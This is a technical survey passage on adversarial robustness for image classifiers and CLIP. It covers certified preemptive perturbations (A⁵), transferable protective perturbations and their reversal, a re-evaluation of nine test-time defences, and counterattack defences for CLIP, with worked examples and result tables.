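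*The Best Defense is a Good Offense* (Frosio and Kautz, 2023) presents A⁵, a framework that optimises the defender's perturbation for certified robustness. It computes bounds on everything an attacker could achieve instead of searching for an attack. In the example, the attacker can change each value of the protected input (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) by up to 0.15, so a lies between 0.45 and 0.75, b between −0.05 and 0.25, and c between 0.25 and 0.55. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.45 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.7 = 0.2. Because this is positive, no attack within the budget can succeed.

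In a network with several layers, the program passes such intervals from layer to layer, and they tend to become too wide. Suppose one layer computes u = 2a and v = a, and the next computes u − v, which is just a. If a lies between 0.45 and 0.75, so does u − v. Interval arithmetic ignores the connection between u and v. It subtracts the highest v from the lowest u, and the lowest v from the highest u, which gives a range from 0.15 to 1.05. CROWN keeps track of such connections with linear formulas, which gives tighter bounds but takes too much computation for large networks. Frosio and Kautz use CROWN-IBP, a compromise between CROWN and interval arithmetic.

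The bounds give a margin for each wrong class j, and the margins give a worst-case loss that the defender can minimise with ordinary gradients:

```
m_j = (lowest possible score of the correct class) − (highest possible score of class j)

worst-case loss = log( 1 + sum over wrong classes j of e^(−m_j) )
```

If every margin is positive, the image has a robustness certificate. In the two-class example, the defender's perturbation raises the margin from −0.2 to 0.2 and lowers the worst-case loss from 0.80 to 0.60.

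Instead of running this minimisation for every new picture, A⁵ can use a second network, the robustifier. It takes a picture and returns one number z_i per pixel value, from which the device computes the perturbation

```
δ_i = ε_D · ( 2 / (1 + e^(−z_i)) − 1 )
```

The fraction lies between 0 and 2, so the change stays within the defender's budget ε_D. During training, the robustifier's designer uses the true labels to compute the worst-case loss. Once trained, the robustifier needs no label from the user or the classifier, and it perturbs a picture in a single pass. The CIFAR-10 version has only three layers, and Frosio and Kautz suggest putting it in a camera's firmware. The device maker then perturbs the pictures, using a robustifier designed for one particular classifier. Alternatively, the model owner and device maker can train the classifier and robustifier together, so that each adapts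 to the other.

Frosio and Kautz report error rates, which correspond to these accuracies on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with a budget of 8/255:

| Scheme | Defender's budget | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training, no perturbation | 0 | 45.40 | 33.66 | 32.89 |
| Robustifier with fixed classifier | 8/255 | 46.76 | 38.62 | 38.07 |
| Robustifier and classifier trained together | 8/255 | 49.26 | 43.37 | 40.51 |
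| The same, best setting | 32/255 | 64.74 | 62.87 | 57.24 |

Frosio and Kautz emphasise improvements of 19 points in clean accuracy and 24 in certified accuracy, which they get by giving the defender four times the attacker's budget. With equal budgets, joint training adds about 4 and 8 points. The robustifier changes most pixels by nearly the full 32/255 it is allowed, which is about an eighth of the brightness range. Changes this large could matter to someone who wants to look at the photograph, though they may not matter if only a robot uses it.

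The certificate also lowers accuracy substantially. With both budgets at 8/255, Moon and colleagues' protected images kept 81.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, while certified accuracy here was 40.51%. Certified training works much better on MNIST, where joint training with both budgets at 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) raised certified accuracy from 90.02% to 98.62% and clean accuracy from 98.59% to 99.16%.

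An A⁵ robustifier can't protect a classifier trained without any defence. When Frosio and Kautz tried it with such a classifier on MNIST, no image got a certificate at any defence budget. The classifier must already be fairly robust, so that there are safe regions the perturbation can move images into.

A defender who knows an image's true label can improve accuracy much more than one who does not. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, Frosio and Kautz optimised a separate perturbation for each image using its true label, which raised clean accuracy from 24.67% to 81.86%. The perturbations contained patterns specific to each class, so the defender was largely encoding the label in the image. The robustifier, which has to work without the label, reached only 28.50% even with joint training. Frosio and Kautz treat the version that uses labels as a theoretical baseline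 without practical use.

### What the certificate covers

An A⁵ certificate covers every change to the protected picture within the attacker's budget. It holds whichever attack they run, even if they know the original picture and the weights of both the classifier and the robustifier, because this knowledge doesn't let them go any further from the protected picture. In the example, the damaging point (0.35, 0.35, 0.15) is too far from the protected input for the certificate to cover.

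The certificate doesn't cover larger changes, and an interceptor who is able to replace the whole file can make them. The certificate also applies only to the classifier for which the program computed the bounds. Frosio and Kautz say they don't know whether the protection carries over to other classifiers.

Frosio and Kautz also assume a protected environment, in which the robustifier runs on the device that takes the picture. The attacker may study the robustifier but may not interfere with its internal state or change the picture before it has finished. Malware on the phone would violate this assumption, as would stickers on the object being photographed. They think the framework could be extended to cover stickers, but they did not test this.

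The same optimisation can change the shapes of printed characters, as with the unadversarial objects in the previous section. Here the defender designs the whole reading system, including the typeface and the classifier, and optimises the shapes of 62 characters. A simulated scanner rotates, shifts, blurs and recolours the characters. The attacker may then change each pixel of the scan by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

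| Scheme | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 99.11 | 0 |
| Certified training | 96.15 | 86.15 |
| Certified training, then new characters | 96.92 | 88.16 |
| Characters and classifier optimised together | 99.27 | 95.80 |

New characters alone add about 2 points of certified accuracy. Most of the improvement comes from adapting the classifier to them, which also removes the usual loss of clean accuracy. The certificates cover digital changes to individual simulated scans. They don't guarantee anything about ink on the page or about every possible angle and blur.

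### Faster perturbations for classifiers the user doesn't know

A user rarely has the weights of the service's classifier, and may not want to wait for a hundred rounds of optimisation. *Towards Efficient Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a preprint later retitled *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing*, addresses both problems. The user again perturbs the image, with software that runs two networks, neither of which has to be the service's classifier. An accurate ordinary classifier supplies the label, and a small adversarially trained network, called the backbone, supplies the gradients.

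The software makes only two updates to the image, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies for each update instead of taking many steps. The first update lowers the backbone's loss directly. The second computes an attack on the backbone and moves the image in the opposite direction, which is meant to keep the perturbation from fitting the backbone too closely. On the same graphics processor, a CIFAR-10 image took 0.02 seconds with this method and 33.92 seconds with Moon and colleagues' method.

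The researchers tested the protected CIFAR-10 pictures on the network by Bartoldson and colleagues that leads the RobustBench table, with budgets of 8/255:

| Protection | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 74.0 |
| A⁵ | 93.3 | 73.7 |
| Moon and colleagues | 92.4 | 82.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | 95.9 | 86.3 |

These figures are not comparable with the leaderboard's, because a defender perturbed every test picture before the attack. The attacker's budget is measured from the protected picture. The A⁵ result suggests that a robustifier trained for one classifier doesn't protect pictures when another classifies them, although a competitor ran this test under conditions that A⁵ was not designed for.

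Clean accuracy rises because the user's software labels the picture with a separate, good classifier and then perturbs it to make the service's network more likely to output that label. The gain is largest for weak networks. One labelled 84.1% of clean pictures correctly without the perturbation and 91.6% with it.

### Can an attacker undo the perturbation?

Wang and colleagues also devised a way to reverse such perturbations. The attacker applies the defence a second time and subtracts the change from the protected picture. In the three-coordinate example, applying the defence again changes (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) to (0.7, 0, 0.5), a difference of (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). Subtracting this from (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) gives the original, (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The method works because the gradient points the same way at the original and protected pictures, though in a deep network this is only approximately true.

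The attacker needs the right backbone to recover the original input. If they wrongly believe that the score falls as c rises, their second application changes the input by (0.1, −0.1, −0.1), and the subtraction gives (0.5, 0.2, 0.5). The third coordinate is then 0.2 from its original value, twice as far as before the subtraction.

With the exact backbone and settings, the reversal lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 86.3% to 76.2%. Accuracy without the defence is 74.0%, so the attacker removed about four fifths of the protection. The same procedure lowered accuracy for a two-round version of Moon and colleagues' method from 80.5% to 73.6%, slightly below the undefended figure. Moon and colleagues' own white-box attacker had never succeeded with per-pixel budgets, so this result is a further reason to distrust the white-box figures, though the two tests differ in the number of rounds and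 in how they limit the attacker.

Wang and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the backbone. In their tests, attackers who had to train a substitute backbone couldn't undo the protection, even when the substitute had the same architecture, and JPEG compression and a denoising network also failed. This is fairly good evidence that the protection holds if the defender trains their own backbone and keeps it private.

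The backbones in the experiments, however, are public. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use public networks for the reversal, but argue that it would be hard to identify the exact network, preprocessing and settings. They cite the failure of the weaker reversals as support, but report no search through the public candidates. Such a search might take little computation. Bunzel counted 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at this budget on RobustBench, so a secret choice among them adds less than seven bits of secrecy. The defence took 0.23 seconds with the largest backbone tested, and at that speed an attacker could try all 98 in under half a minute. The attacker would still have to recognise the right one. A protected picture should have an unusually low loss under the backbone used to protect it, which might be enough to identify that backbone, but this would have to be tested.

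If a company puts the same private backbone in an app for millions of users, anyone who installs the app can try to extract it. Replacing a leaked backbone requires another round of adversarial training, although Wang and colleagues found that a small network is enough. The claim that only an unrealistic attacker can reverse the defence is therefore plausible if the backbone is private, but unproven if it is public.

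### Signatures and ordinary classifiers

A digital signature is the usual remedy for tampering in transit. The user's device signs the file, and the service rejects it if even one pixel has changed. This works against changes of any size, and the classifier doesn't have to be robust. In an earlier version of their preprint, Wang and colleagues claimed that protective perturbations have an advantage over cryptography because the receiver doesn't have to do anything extra, such as decrypting the message. That would make them useful to people whose pictures go to services that don't check signatures.

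But the service has to run a robust classifier. When Wang and colleagues tried their perturbations on two networks with ordinary training, accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 0.0% to 0.4% on one and from 2.5% to 4.0% on the other. Using the target network itself as the backbone barely helped. They attribute this to an ordinary network having so many directions in which an attacker can do damage that one small perturbation can't block them all. A user who doesn't control the classifier therefore depends on its owner having chosen adversarial training. An owner willing to do that to protect intercepted uploads could check signatures instead, with much less effort.

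## Inputs re-optimised at test time: nine defences re-evaluated

A user can protect a photograph before sending it, but a classifier's owner often receives pictures from strangers, some of which an attacker may already have altered. In a test-time defence, the owner therefore perturbs every incoming picture, without knowing its true label or whether anyone has attacked it.

### Raising confidence in the predicted label

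Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, put an extra layer in front of a finished classifier. The classifier labels the incoming picture x, and the anti-adversary layer then looks for a perturbation γ that makes the classifier more confident in that label:

```
ŷ = the label that the classifier gives to x
choose γ to minimise:  L(θ, x + γ, ŷ)
answer with the classifier's output for x + γ
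```

The layer takes two signed gradient steps of 0.15 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with no projection afterwards. A pixel can therefore change by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the 8/255 the attacker is allowed. The owner doesn't have to retrain anything, and clean accuracy hardly changes.

In the three-coordinate example, the attacker has changed the input to (0.35, 0.35, 0.15), with a score of −0.2. An owner with a budget of 0.1 who trusts the wrong label then moves it to (0.25, 0.45, 0.05), which lowers the score to −0.6. The loss for the predicted label, which the owner is minimising, falls from 0.60 to 0.44, but the loss for the true label rises from 0.80 to 1.04. Correcting the error would now take a change of more than 0.15 per coordinate, up from just over 0.05.

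Alfarra and colleagues accept that any perturbation that makes the underlying classifier mislabel an input also defeats the layer. Yet when they ran AutoAttack on the strongest of their five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy rose from 60.53% without the layer to 79.21% with it. Since the layer corrects no errors, the gain must come from AutoAttack missing errors that remain.

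### A harder search with the same decision boundary

The decision boundary consists of the inputs where the label changes. The layer leaves this boundary where it was, but an attacker gets less information on the way to it. Suppose that the layer shifts each score by 10 instead of 0.4:

| Score without the layer | Probability of the correct label, no layer | Probability of the correct label, with layer |
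|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 59.9% | 99.997% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 99.996% |
| −0.2 | 45.0% | 0.004% |

Without the layer, an attacker trying small changes can see the probability fall whenever a change helps. The layer keeps the probability nearly constant until the label flips, and rounding may hide the little movement that remains. Croce and colleagues argue that any measured gain from the layer can only come from this obfuscation, which disrupts both PGD and black-box attacks that rely on scores.

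Alfarra and colleagues analyse the effect for SimBA, a black-box attack that picks one pixel value at a time, tries it ε higher and ε lower, and keeps the version with the higher loss. They assume that the layer moves the same value back by (1 − c)ε, which leaves a net change of cε. If c is zero or less, the attack makes no progress. If c lies between 0 and 1, the number of queries grows by the factor

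```
G(c) = ( ρ/n − Lε/2 ) / ( c · ( ρ/n − Lεc/2 ) )
```

Here n is the number of pixel values, L limits how fast the gradient can change, and ρ is the gradient size at which the search stops. For c = 0.5, the theorem's conditions put G between 1.33 and 2. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the layer would have to move the same pixel value that the attacker has just tried, and because the formula compares how many queries are sufficient for the attacker, not how many are necessary.

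An attacker can also bypass the layer in two ways. The first is to compute the perturbation on the underlying network and submit the result. When Croce and colleagues did this, robust accuracy was 63.7% with or without the layer. The second is to use only the predicted label, which the layer leaves unchanged. RayS, an attack of this type, reduced accuracy to 66.6% with 10,000 queries per picture, again with or without the layer. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried label-only attacks, but reported 86.0% accuracy in both cases, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%. Croce and colleagues suspect that Alfarra's group misused the attack or stopped it too early.

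### Raising the loss for every class

*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that many attacked pictures are fragile. On one adversarially trained network, adding random noise to the attacked pictures reduced the success rate of Square Attack from 40.55% to 32.21%. Square Attack stops as soon as the label flips, so its pictures lie just beyond the decision boundary, and a small change can move them back across it. Pictures attacked with PGD were much less fragile.

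Their method, Hedge Defense, replaces the noise with an optimised perturbation. It raises the summed loss for all the classes, so it needs no label:

```
choose δ to maximise:  sum over all classes c of  L(θ, x + δ, c)   with every |δ_i| ≤ 8/255
```

The program starts from a random point within the budget and takes 20 steps of 4/255. The sum is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, so raising it makes the prediction less uniform. Wu and colleagues expect this to favour the true class because, they argue, adversarial training makes the network's output for that class less sensitive to the pixels than its output for the others. An attack on all classes at once would then mainly damage the false ones.

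A small example with three classes and one input value shows how this can work. After an attack, the classifier gives a wrong class 45%, the true class 40% and a third class 15%. If raising the input by 0.1 lowers the scores of the three classes by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the probabilities become 42%, 45% and 13%, and the true class leads. The summed loss rises from 3.61 to 3.73, so Hedge Defense would choose this move. The anti-adversary layer would lower the input instead, because that makes the classifier more confident in the wrong class.

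With only two classes, Hedge Defense loses this ability. In the three-coordinate example, the summed loss at score s is log(1 + e^(−s)) + log(1 + e^s), which is smallest at s = 0 and grows in both directions. The gradient steps therefore move the score from −0.2 to −0.6, as with the anti-adversary layer, unless the random starting point is on the correct side of the boundary. Wu and colleagues explain their method with a two-class linear model in which it does correct errors, but the defender in that model lowers the sum of the two raw scores, whereas the algorithm's objective is the summed cross-entropy.

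On the best CIFAR-10 network that Wu and colleagues tested, Hedge Defense raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%. When they counted an image as correct only if all nine attacks in a set failed, the gain was smaller, from 66.15% to 68.61%. Clean accuracy fell by about half a point. For these tests, they optimised the attacks against the underlying network without the defence, arguing that a defence should not interfere with the attack. This breaks Carlini and colleagues' rule that evaluations need adaptive attacks. Wu and colleagues also tried some defence-aware attacks and reported that Hedge Defense survived them.

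### An attack chosen for each defence

RobustBench excludes defences that optimise during inference, because AutoAttack isn't reliable against them. Croce and colleagues therefore chose an attack for each of nine such defences. Their white-box attacker knows everything about a defence except its random numbers. The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 (in per cent, with a budget of 8/255 except where noted) and inference time as a multiple of the underlying model's.

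| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Underlying model alone | Time | Attack used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× | RayS |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× | Transfer, APGD with BPDA and EoT |
| ADP (Yoon and colleagues) | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× | APGD with EoT |
| SODEF (Kang and colleagues) | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× | Transfer, APGD |
| AID-Purifier (Hwang and colleagues) | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× | APGD with BPDA |
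| Contrastive purification (Mao and colleagues) | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× | APGD with BPDA and EoT |
| ATLD+ (Qian and colleagues) | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× | APGD |
| SOAP (Shi and colleagues) | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× | APGD with BPDA |
| Closed-loop control (Chen and colleagues), budget 2/255 | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× | APGD with BPDA |

ADP adds noise to a picture, removes it in ten steps with a second network, repeats this ten times and averages the classifier's answers. Its designers had attacked it with BPDA, using a crude approximation of the whole cleaning process. The approximation was unnecessary because every step of the defence has a usable gradient. Croce and colleagues computed the gradient through the defence and averaged it over 200 random runs at each step of their attack. Ten attack steps halved the reported accuracy.

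SOAP adjusts a picture until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it. Its exact gradient was hard to use, so Croce and colleagues averaged gradients over SOAP's intermediate pictures, which pushes every stage of the adjustment towards a wrong label. For Hedge Defense, they shortened the defence from 20 steps to 5 while computing the perturbation, and averaged over four random starts. They then tested the resulting pictures on the full 20-step version.

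Closed-loop control corrects the activations inside the network. An attacker only needs to make the final label wrong, whatever those corrections are. The defence's designers thought an adaptive attack infeasible, partly because they believed it would have to drive the corrections to zero. Croce and colleagues repeated the original test and got the 34.5% in the table, whereas the designers had reported about 50%.

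Some of the inflated figures came from a default setting in AutoAttack, which returns the original image when the attack fails or the classifier already misclassified it. Several designers had run AutoAttack on the underlying network and tested the defended network on the images it returned. If the underlying network is fairly robust, most of those images are unperturbed. Croce and colleagues transferred the highest-loss version of each image that APGD found, even when the underlying network still classified it correctly. This lowered SODEF's accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%.

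Four of the nine defences (Hedge Defense, SODEF, AID-Purifier and contrastive purification) weakened the underlying model. Three of these losses are 2 points or less, and most of the tests used 1,000 pictures, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Contrastive purification may also have performed worse because Croce and colleagues processed pictures in batches of 50 instead of 512 to fit the defence on one graphics processor. There is stronger evidence that none of the five defences built on an adversarially trained model improved its robust accuracy.

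ADP gave an ordinary classifier some robustness, but its 33.7% is well below the 44.04% of the old adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, which needs a single pass per picture.

Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, later re-tested three of the nine defences on three other CIFAR-10 networks. They ran nine attacks and counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded. The anti-adversary layer changed robust accuracy by at most 0.01 points, Hedge Defense by between −0.40 and +0.10, and SODEF by between −0.34 and +0.50. These results suggest that Hedge Defense and SODEF are closer to useless than harmful, and they support the main finding of the earlier study.

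### Recommendations for evaluators

Croce and colleagues recommend six steps for anyone who evaluates a test-time defence:

1. Transfer attacks from the underlying model, and from other models too. Include perturbations that raised the loss without changing the label.
2. Use black-box attacks, both with scores and with labels only, to check that the defended model is more robust than the underlying one.
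3. Run strong gradient attacks on the complete defence where possible.
4. If the gradients fail, try several BPDA approximations, including ones that use the intermediate pictures.
5. If the defence is random, average over runs or fix the random numbers at each attack step.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and check that it does better than the standard ones.

The last check would have exposed problems in two of the nine papers, where the designers' adaptive attacks did worse than ordinary ones. An attacker who knows about the defence can always use the ordinary attack instead, so a worse result means the adaptive search was poor. In SOAP's evaluation, single-step FGSM often beat multi-step PGD, which is another warning sign.

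Despite these results, Croce and colleagues still consider test-time defences promising. Such defences can adapt to each image, which a static model cannot, and similar methods have already helped with natural changes such as blur and noise. The failure of these nine defences also doesn't rule out a different design that works. Croce and colleagues ask future designers to weigh any gain in robustness against the added computation, but suggest that this computation could be an advantage if it forced the attacker to do even more work.

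### Whether a slow attack counts as protection

Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, make the attacker's computation an explicit aim. Their defence is a form of diffusion purification, in which the owner adds noise to a picture and uses an image generator to remove it step by step. They run two linked purification processes, so an attacker has to compute gradients through both. They compare the result with DiffPure, an earlier defence with one process:

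| Attack | DiffPure: accuracy | DiffPure: attack time per picture | Two processes: accuracy | Two processes: attack time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EoT | 80.92% | 10 minutes | 81.25% | 1.9 hours |
| PGD with EoT | 46.88% | 1.0 hour | 53.12% | 6.3 hours |

The defence by Yeh and colleagues differs from DiffPure mostly in time. The accuracies under PGD are consistent with a test on 32 or 64 images, in which case the 6-point gap comes from two or four images. Under a third attack, their defence kept 93.75% accuracy and DiffPure 46.88%, but Yeh and colleagues say this attack follows only one of the two processes, so it isn't adapted to their defence. They also warn that their figures may overestimate robustness because they approximated the gradients.

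Six hours per picture would deter someone who needs thousands of altered pictures, but probably not someone who needs one good design for a fake road sign. The owner also has to run the defence on every picture, while an attacker runs it only on the pictures they attack. Suppose an owner classifies a million pictures a day with Hedge Defense, which takes 46 times as long as the underlying model. The defence adds the equivalent of 45 million ordinary classifications a day. For an attacker who runs it 1,000 times on each of ten pictures, it adds 450,000, a hundredth of the owner's daily total.

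The attacker may also have a faster method. An attacker can defeat the anti-adversary layer without running it, and can attack Hedge Defense using the shortened version. An attack therefore takes only as long as the fastest known method, and a defence that is slow to attack is also slow to evaluate. When Yeh and colleagues attacked DiffPure with gradients from each of its 100 steps, accuracy fell to 64.06%, compared with 76.56% when they used its designers' code. They were able to test only 64 images.

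Making an attack harder to run is a better defence when the attacker needs more queries, because the model's owner can count, charge for or block them. Alfarra and colleagues emphasise attackers who rely on queries, and call the attacker who knows everything about the anti-adversary layer the least realistic. They suggest using black-box robustness to choose between models that are equally robust in the worst case. NES, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from scores, reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 4.8% after 10,000 queries per picture, compared with 72.7% when the network had the anti-adversary layer.

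The layer could therefore be useful against an attacker who has only the scores and sticks to that method. But an owner could also stop such attacks by returning only the label, which takes no extra computation. Some users need the probabilities, but the layer makes those less informative because it inflates the classifier's confidence in both right and wrong answers. Against either defence, the attacker can switch to RayS or train a substitute network.

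*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a newer defence against attackers who use scores. It shifts the scores consistently, so that the attacker's search goes in a wrong direction. An attacker can average out random noise over many queries, but not a consistent shift. The defence held up better than two earlier ones under the more successful of two adaptive attacks. This is encouraging for the narrow case where attackers must rely on scores, though two attacks are few by the standards of the nine-defence study.

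### Smaller claims since 2022

Later designers have responded to the criticism. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023), which proposes another test-time defence, cites the computation that earlier ones required and their overestimated robustness. *ATAC* (2025), which describes a defence for the image-text model CLIP, includes two attacks built specifically against that defence.

Kulkarni and Weng's own defence changes the network's activations instead of the picture. For each class, they find the 50 most important neurons in the next-to-last layer. At inference, the network predicts a label, switches off most of the neurons that don't matter to that class, and classifies the picture again. The first prediction uses a noisy copy of the picture, so that a perturbation computed on the underlying network is less likely to change it. On CIFAR-10, the defence added between 0.89 and 1.76 points of robust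 accuracy under the nine attacks and doubled the computation.

That gain depends on the noise. On one network, worst-case accuracy was 56.12% both without any defence and with the neurons switched off but no noise. With the neurons switched off and noise added, it was 57.46% or 57.88%, depending on how Kulkarni and Weng ranked the neurons. Noise alone added 0.02 points. An attacker who found a better way to make the noisy first guess wrong might therefore remove the whole gain. Even so, Kulkarni and Weng followed most of the recommended steps, and they claim a gain of less than two points, whereas the 2021 papers claimed gains of between 6 and 19 points under AutoAttack.

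Some owners also let the network adjust its own parameters to the unlabelled pictures it receives. One such method, Tent, does this to make the network's predictions more confident, which the anti-adversary layer does by changing the picture. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that Tent's accuracy fell to 4.98% under PGD attacks transferred from another model. The paper adds a wrapper, SAFER, which combines predictions from several randomly altered views of each picture and protects against such attacks. After testing an attacker who averages over the same random views, the paper claims robustness only to black-box transfer attacks and calls attackers who know the defence an open challenge.

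## Counter-perturbations at test time for the image-text model CLIP

The nine test-time defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested in 2022 protected classifiers that have a fixed list of classes. Since 2025, several teams have applied similar ideas to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures paired with text. Whoever deploys CLIP writes the possible labels as short phrases, and CLIP assigns each picture the phrase that fits best. It needs no training on those labels.

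CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder f turns a picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder g turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into an embedding of the same length. CLIP then compares the directions of the embeddings:

```
s_c = cosine of the angle between f(x) and g("a photo of a c")

probability of class c = e^(s_c / T) / ( sum over all classes k of e^(s_k / T) )
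```

The temperature T is usually 0.01, so small differences in angle change the probabilities a lot. If "cat" scores 0.28 and "dog" 0.25, CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 95%. An attacker who lowers the "cat" score to 0.24 reduces the probability of "cat" to 27%, and the label changes to "dog".

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, attacked CLIP on 16 datasets with ten steps of PGD. With a budget of only 1/255, average accuracy fell from 61.51% to 2.70%. An owner could respond with adversarial fine-tuning, which continues training from the finished weights on attacked pictures. The three fine-tuned versions tested in the paper kept between 20.00% and 28.76% accuracy under attack, but their clean accuracy dropped to between 40.25% and 51.02%. The fine-tuning used only Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy rose on that dataset and fell on most of the others, so the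 networks lost some of the generality that makes CLIP useful. New weights would also affect the many systems that share the same CLIP encoder for searching, labelling and locating objects. A defence that leaves the weights unchanged avoids both problems.

### Pushing the embedding away from where it lies

Xing and colleagues call their defence test-time counterattacks, or TTC. The owner, whom they call the end user, perturbs each incoming picture before CLIP classifies it. The method depends on what they call false stability: a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked picture less than that of a clean one. They measure this movement, the drift, as a share of the embedding's length:

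```
drift = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖       where n is random noise

choose δ to maximise:  ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖   with every |δ_i| ≤ 4/255
```

The defence has four steps:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 per pixel and measure the drift.
2. If the drift is 0.2 or more, treat the picture as clean and classify it with the noise still on it.
3. Otherwise, start from the noise and take two PGD steps that move the embedding as far as possible from its current position.
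4. Average the noise and the two later perturbations, with most of the weight on the last, and classify the result.

With the default settings, the weights in step 4 are about 2%, 12% and 87%. The search uses only the image encoder, so it needs no label, true or predicted. The anti-adversary layer reinforced whatever label the classifier had predicted, whereas TTC moves the picture away from its current embedding.

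However, the objective does not specify which direction to move the embedding. Suppose that embeddings lie on a circle, with "dog" at 0° and "cat" at 60°, so that the label changes at 30°. An attacker has moved a picture of a dog from 20° to 40°. A counterattack that shifts it by 15° could put it at 25°, which corrects the label, or at 55°, which makes the error worse. Both shifts score the same. Xing and colleagues reason that the attack has trapped the picture in a "toxic surrounding" and that the encoder can be used to move it out, but only experiments can show how often this corrects the label.

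Their explanation of false stability is also incomplete. For small noise, f(x + n) is roughly f(x) + Jn, where J lists how fast each number in the embedding changes with each pixel. They argue that PGD follows the directions in which the embedding changes fastest, and that random noise hardly moves along them. But if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the expected squared drift is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of J, so a few unusually steep directions would increase the drift. The measurements on 100 pictures from each dataset are better evidence for the effect than this argument.

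These are the average accuracies on the 16 datasets, in per cent:

| Method | Attacked, 1/255 | Clean | Attacked, 4/255 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a defence | 2.70 | 61.51 | 0.09 | 61.51 |
| Anti-adversary layer | 12.01 | 57.35 | 0.53 | 57.32 |
| Hedge Defense | 13.81 | 56.62 | 1.19 | 56.62 |
| Averaging over nine flips and crops | 33.28 | 61.79 | 7.79 | 61.79 |
| TTC | 39.17 | 59.75 | 20.63 | 55.99 |
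| Best fine-tuned version | 28.76 | 42.30 | 10.70 | 37.58 |

Random noise of the same size as the counterattack gives an average accuracy of only 3.86% at the smaller attack budget, so the optimisation matters. Results vary widely across the datasets behind the averages. At 1/255, TTC keeps 76.70% accuracy on STL10, which has ten broad classes, but only 7.09% on Country211, where CLIP has to identify which of 211 countries a photograph comes from.

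For the larger attack budget, Xing and colleagues raised the number of counterattack steps from two to five. An owner doesn't know the attacker's budget, so can't choose the number this way. Extra steps also lower accuracy on clean pictures, which on ImageNet falls from 59.69% to 49.39% with two steps and to 34.00% with five. Doubling the threshold to 0.4 raises average accuracy under the weaker attack to 44.52%, but lowers clean accuracy to 47.75%, because the defence then misclassifies many more clean pictures as attacked.

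### When an attacker might not know of the defence

In all these tests, the attacker has CLIP's weights but doesn't know that the owner changes the picture afterwards. Most later work on CLIP makes the same assumption. Testing this way means transferring an attack from the underlying model, which is only the first of the six steps that Croce and colleagues recommend for evaluating a test-time defence.

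The assumption that an attacker knows the model but not the defence is plausible in some cases. Anyone can download CLIP's weights, but the code that a company runs around them may be private. Someone who puts altered pictures on the open web, hoping to mislead any system built on CLIP, has no particular owner's defence to study. Neither does an attacker who makes the pictures before the owner installs a defence.

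The assumption that the attacker doesn't know about the defence is much less plausible when the attacker wants to get past a particular company's filter. That attacker can upload test pictures and notice that the usual attack fails. They can then try the published defences, several of which come with code and default settings, or look for a perturbation that works against all of them. TTC draws new random noise for each picture, but an attacker can average over it with EoT. Once the attacker has guessed the method, the owner can't easily replace it.

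### An attack that gives away the label

Su and Balogh correct the embedding instead of the pixels. Their defence, *ATAC*, makes five copies of the picture, one flipped and four rotated by 15° or 30° in either direction. Rotation and flipping tend to disrupt an attacker's perturbation, so the copies' embeddings should lie a little nearer to where the original picture's embedding was before the attack. If the shifts from the picture to its copies point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine above 0.85 between each shift and their mean, the defence treats the picture as attacked. It then moves the embedding by seven times the average shift. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would carry the embedding away from the copies, but the explanation requires the direction given here.)

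With an attack budget of 4/255, ATAC had an average robust accuracy of 80.94% across 13 datasets, compared with 19.74% for TTC. Its clean accuracy was 60.20%, so it did better on attacked pictures than on clean ones. On Country211, it labelled 16.45% of clean pictures correctly and 65.55% of attacked ones.

Su and Balogh attribute this to how the evaluation attack works. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label, which the evaluator takes from the dataset. The perturbation therefore pushes the embedding away from the right answer. A defence that finds and reverses this direction moves the embedding towards the right answer, even if CLIP misclassified the image before the attack.

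As an invented example, take a photograph from Belgium that CLIP wrongly places in the Netherlands:

| Embedding | Score for "Netherlands" | Score for "Belgium" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 0.300 | 0.280 |
| After an untargeted attack | 0.270 | 0.180 |
| Average of the five copies | 0.275 | 0.200 |
| After ATAC's correction | 0.305 | 0.320 |

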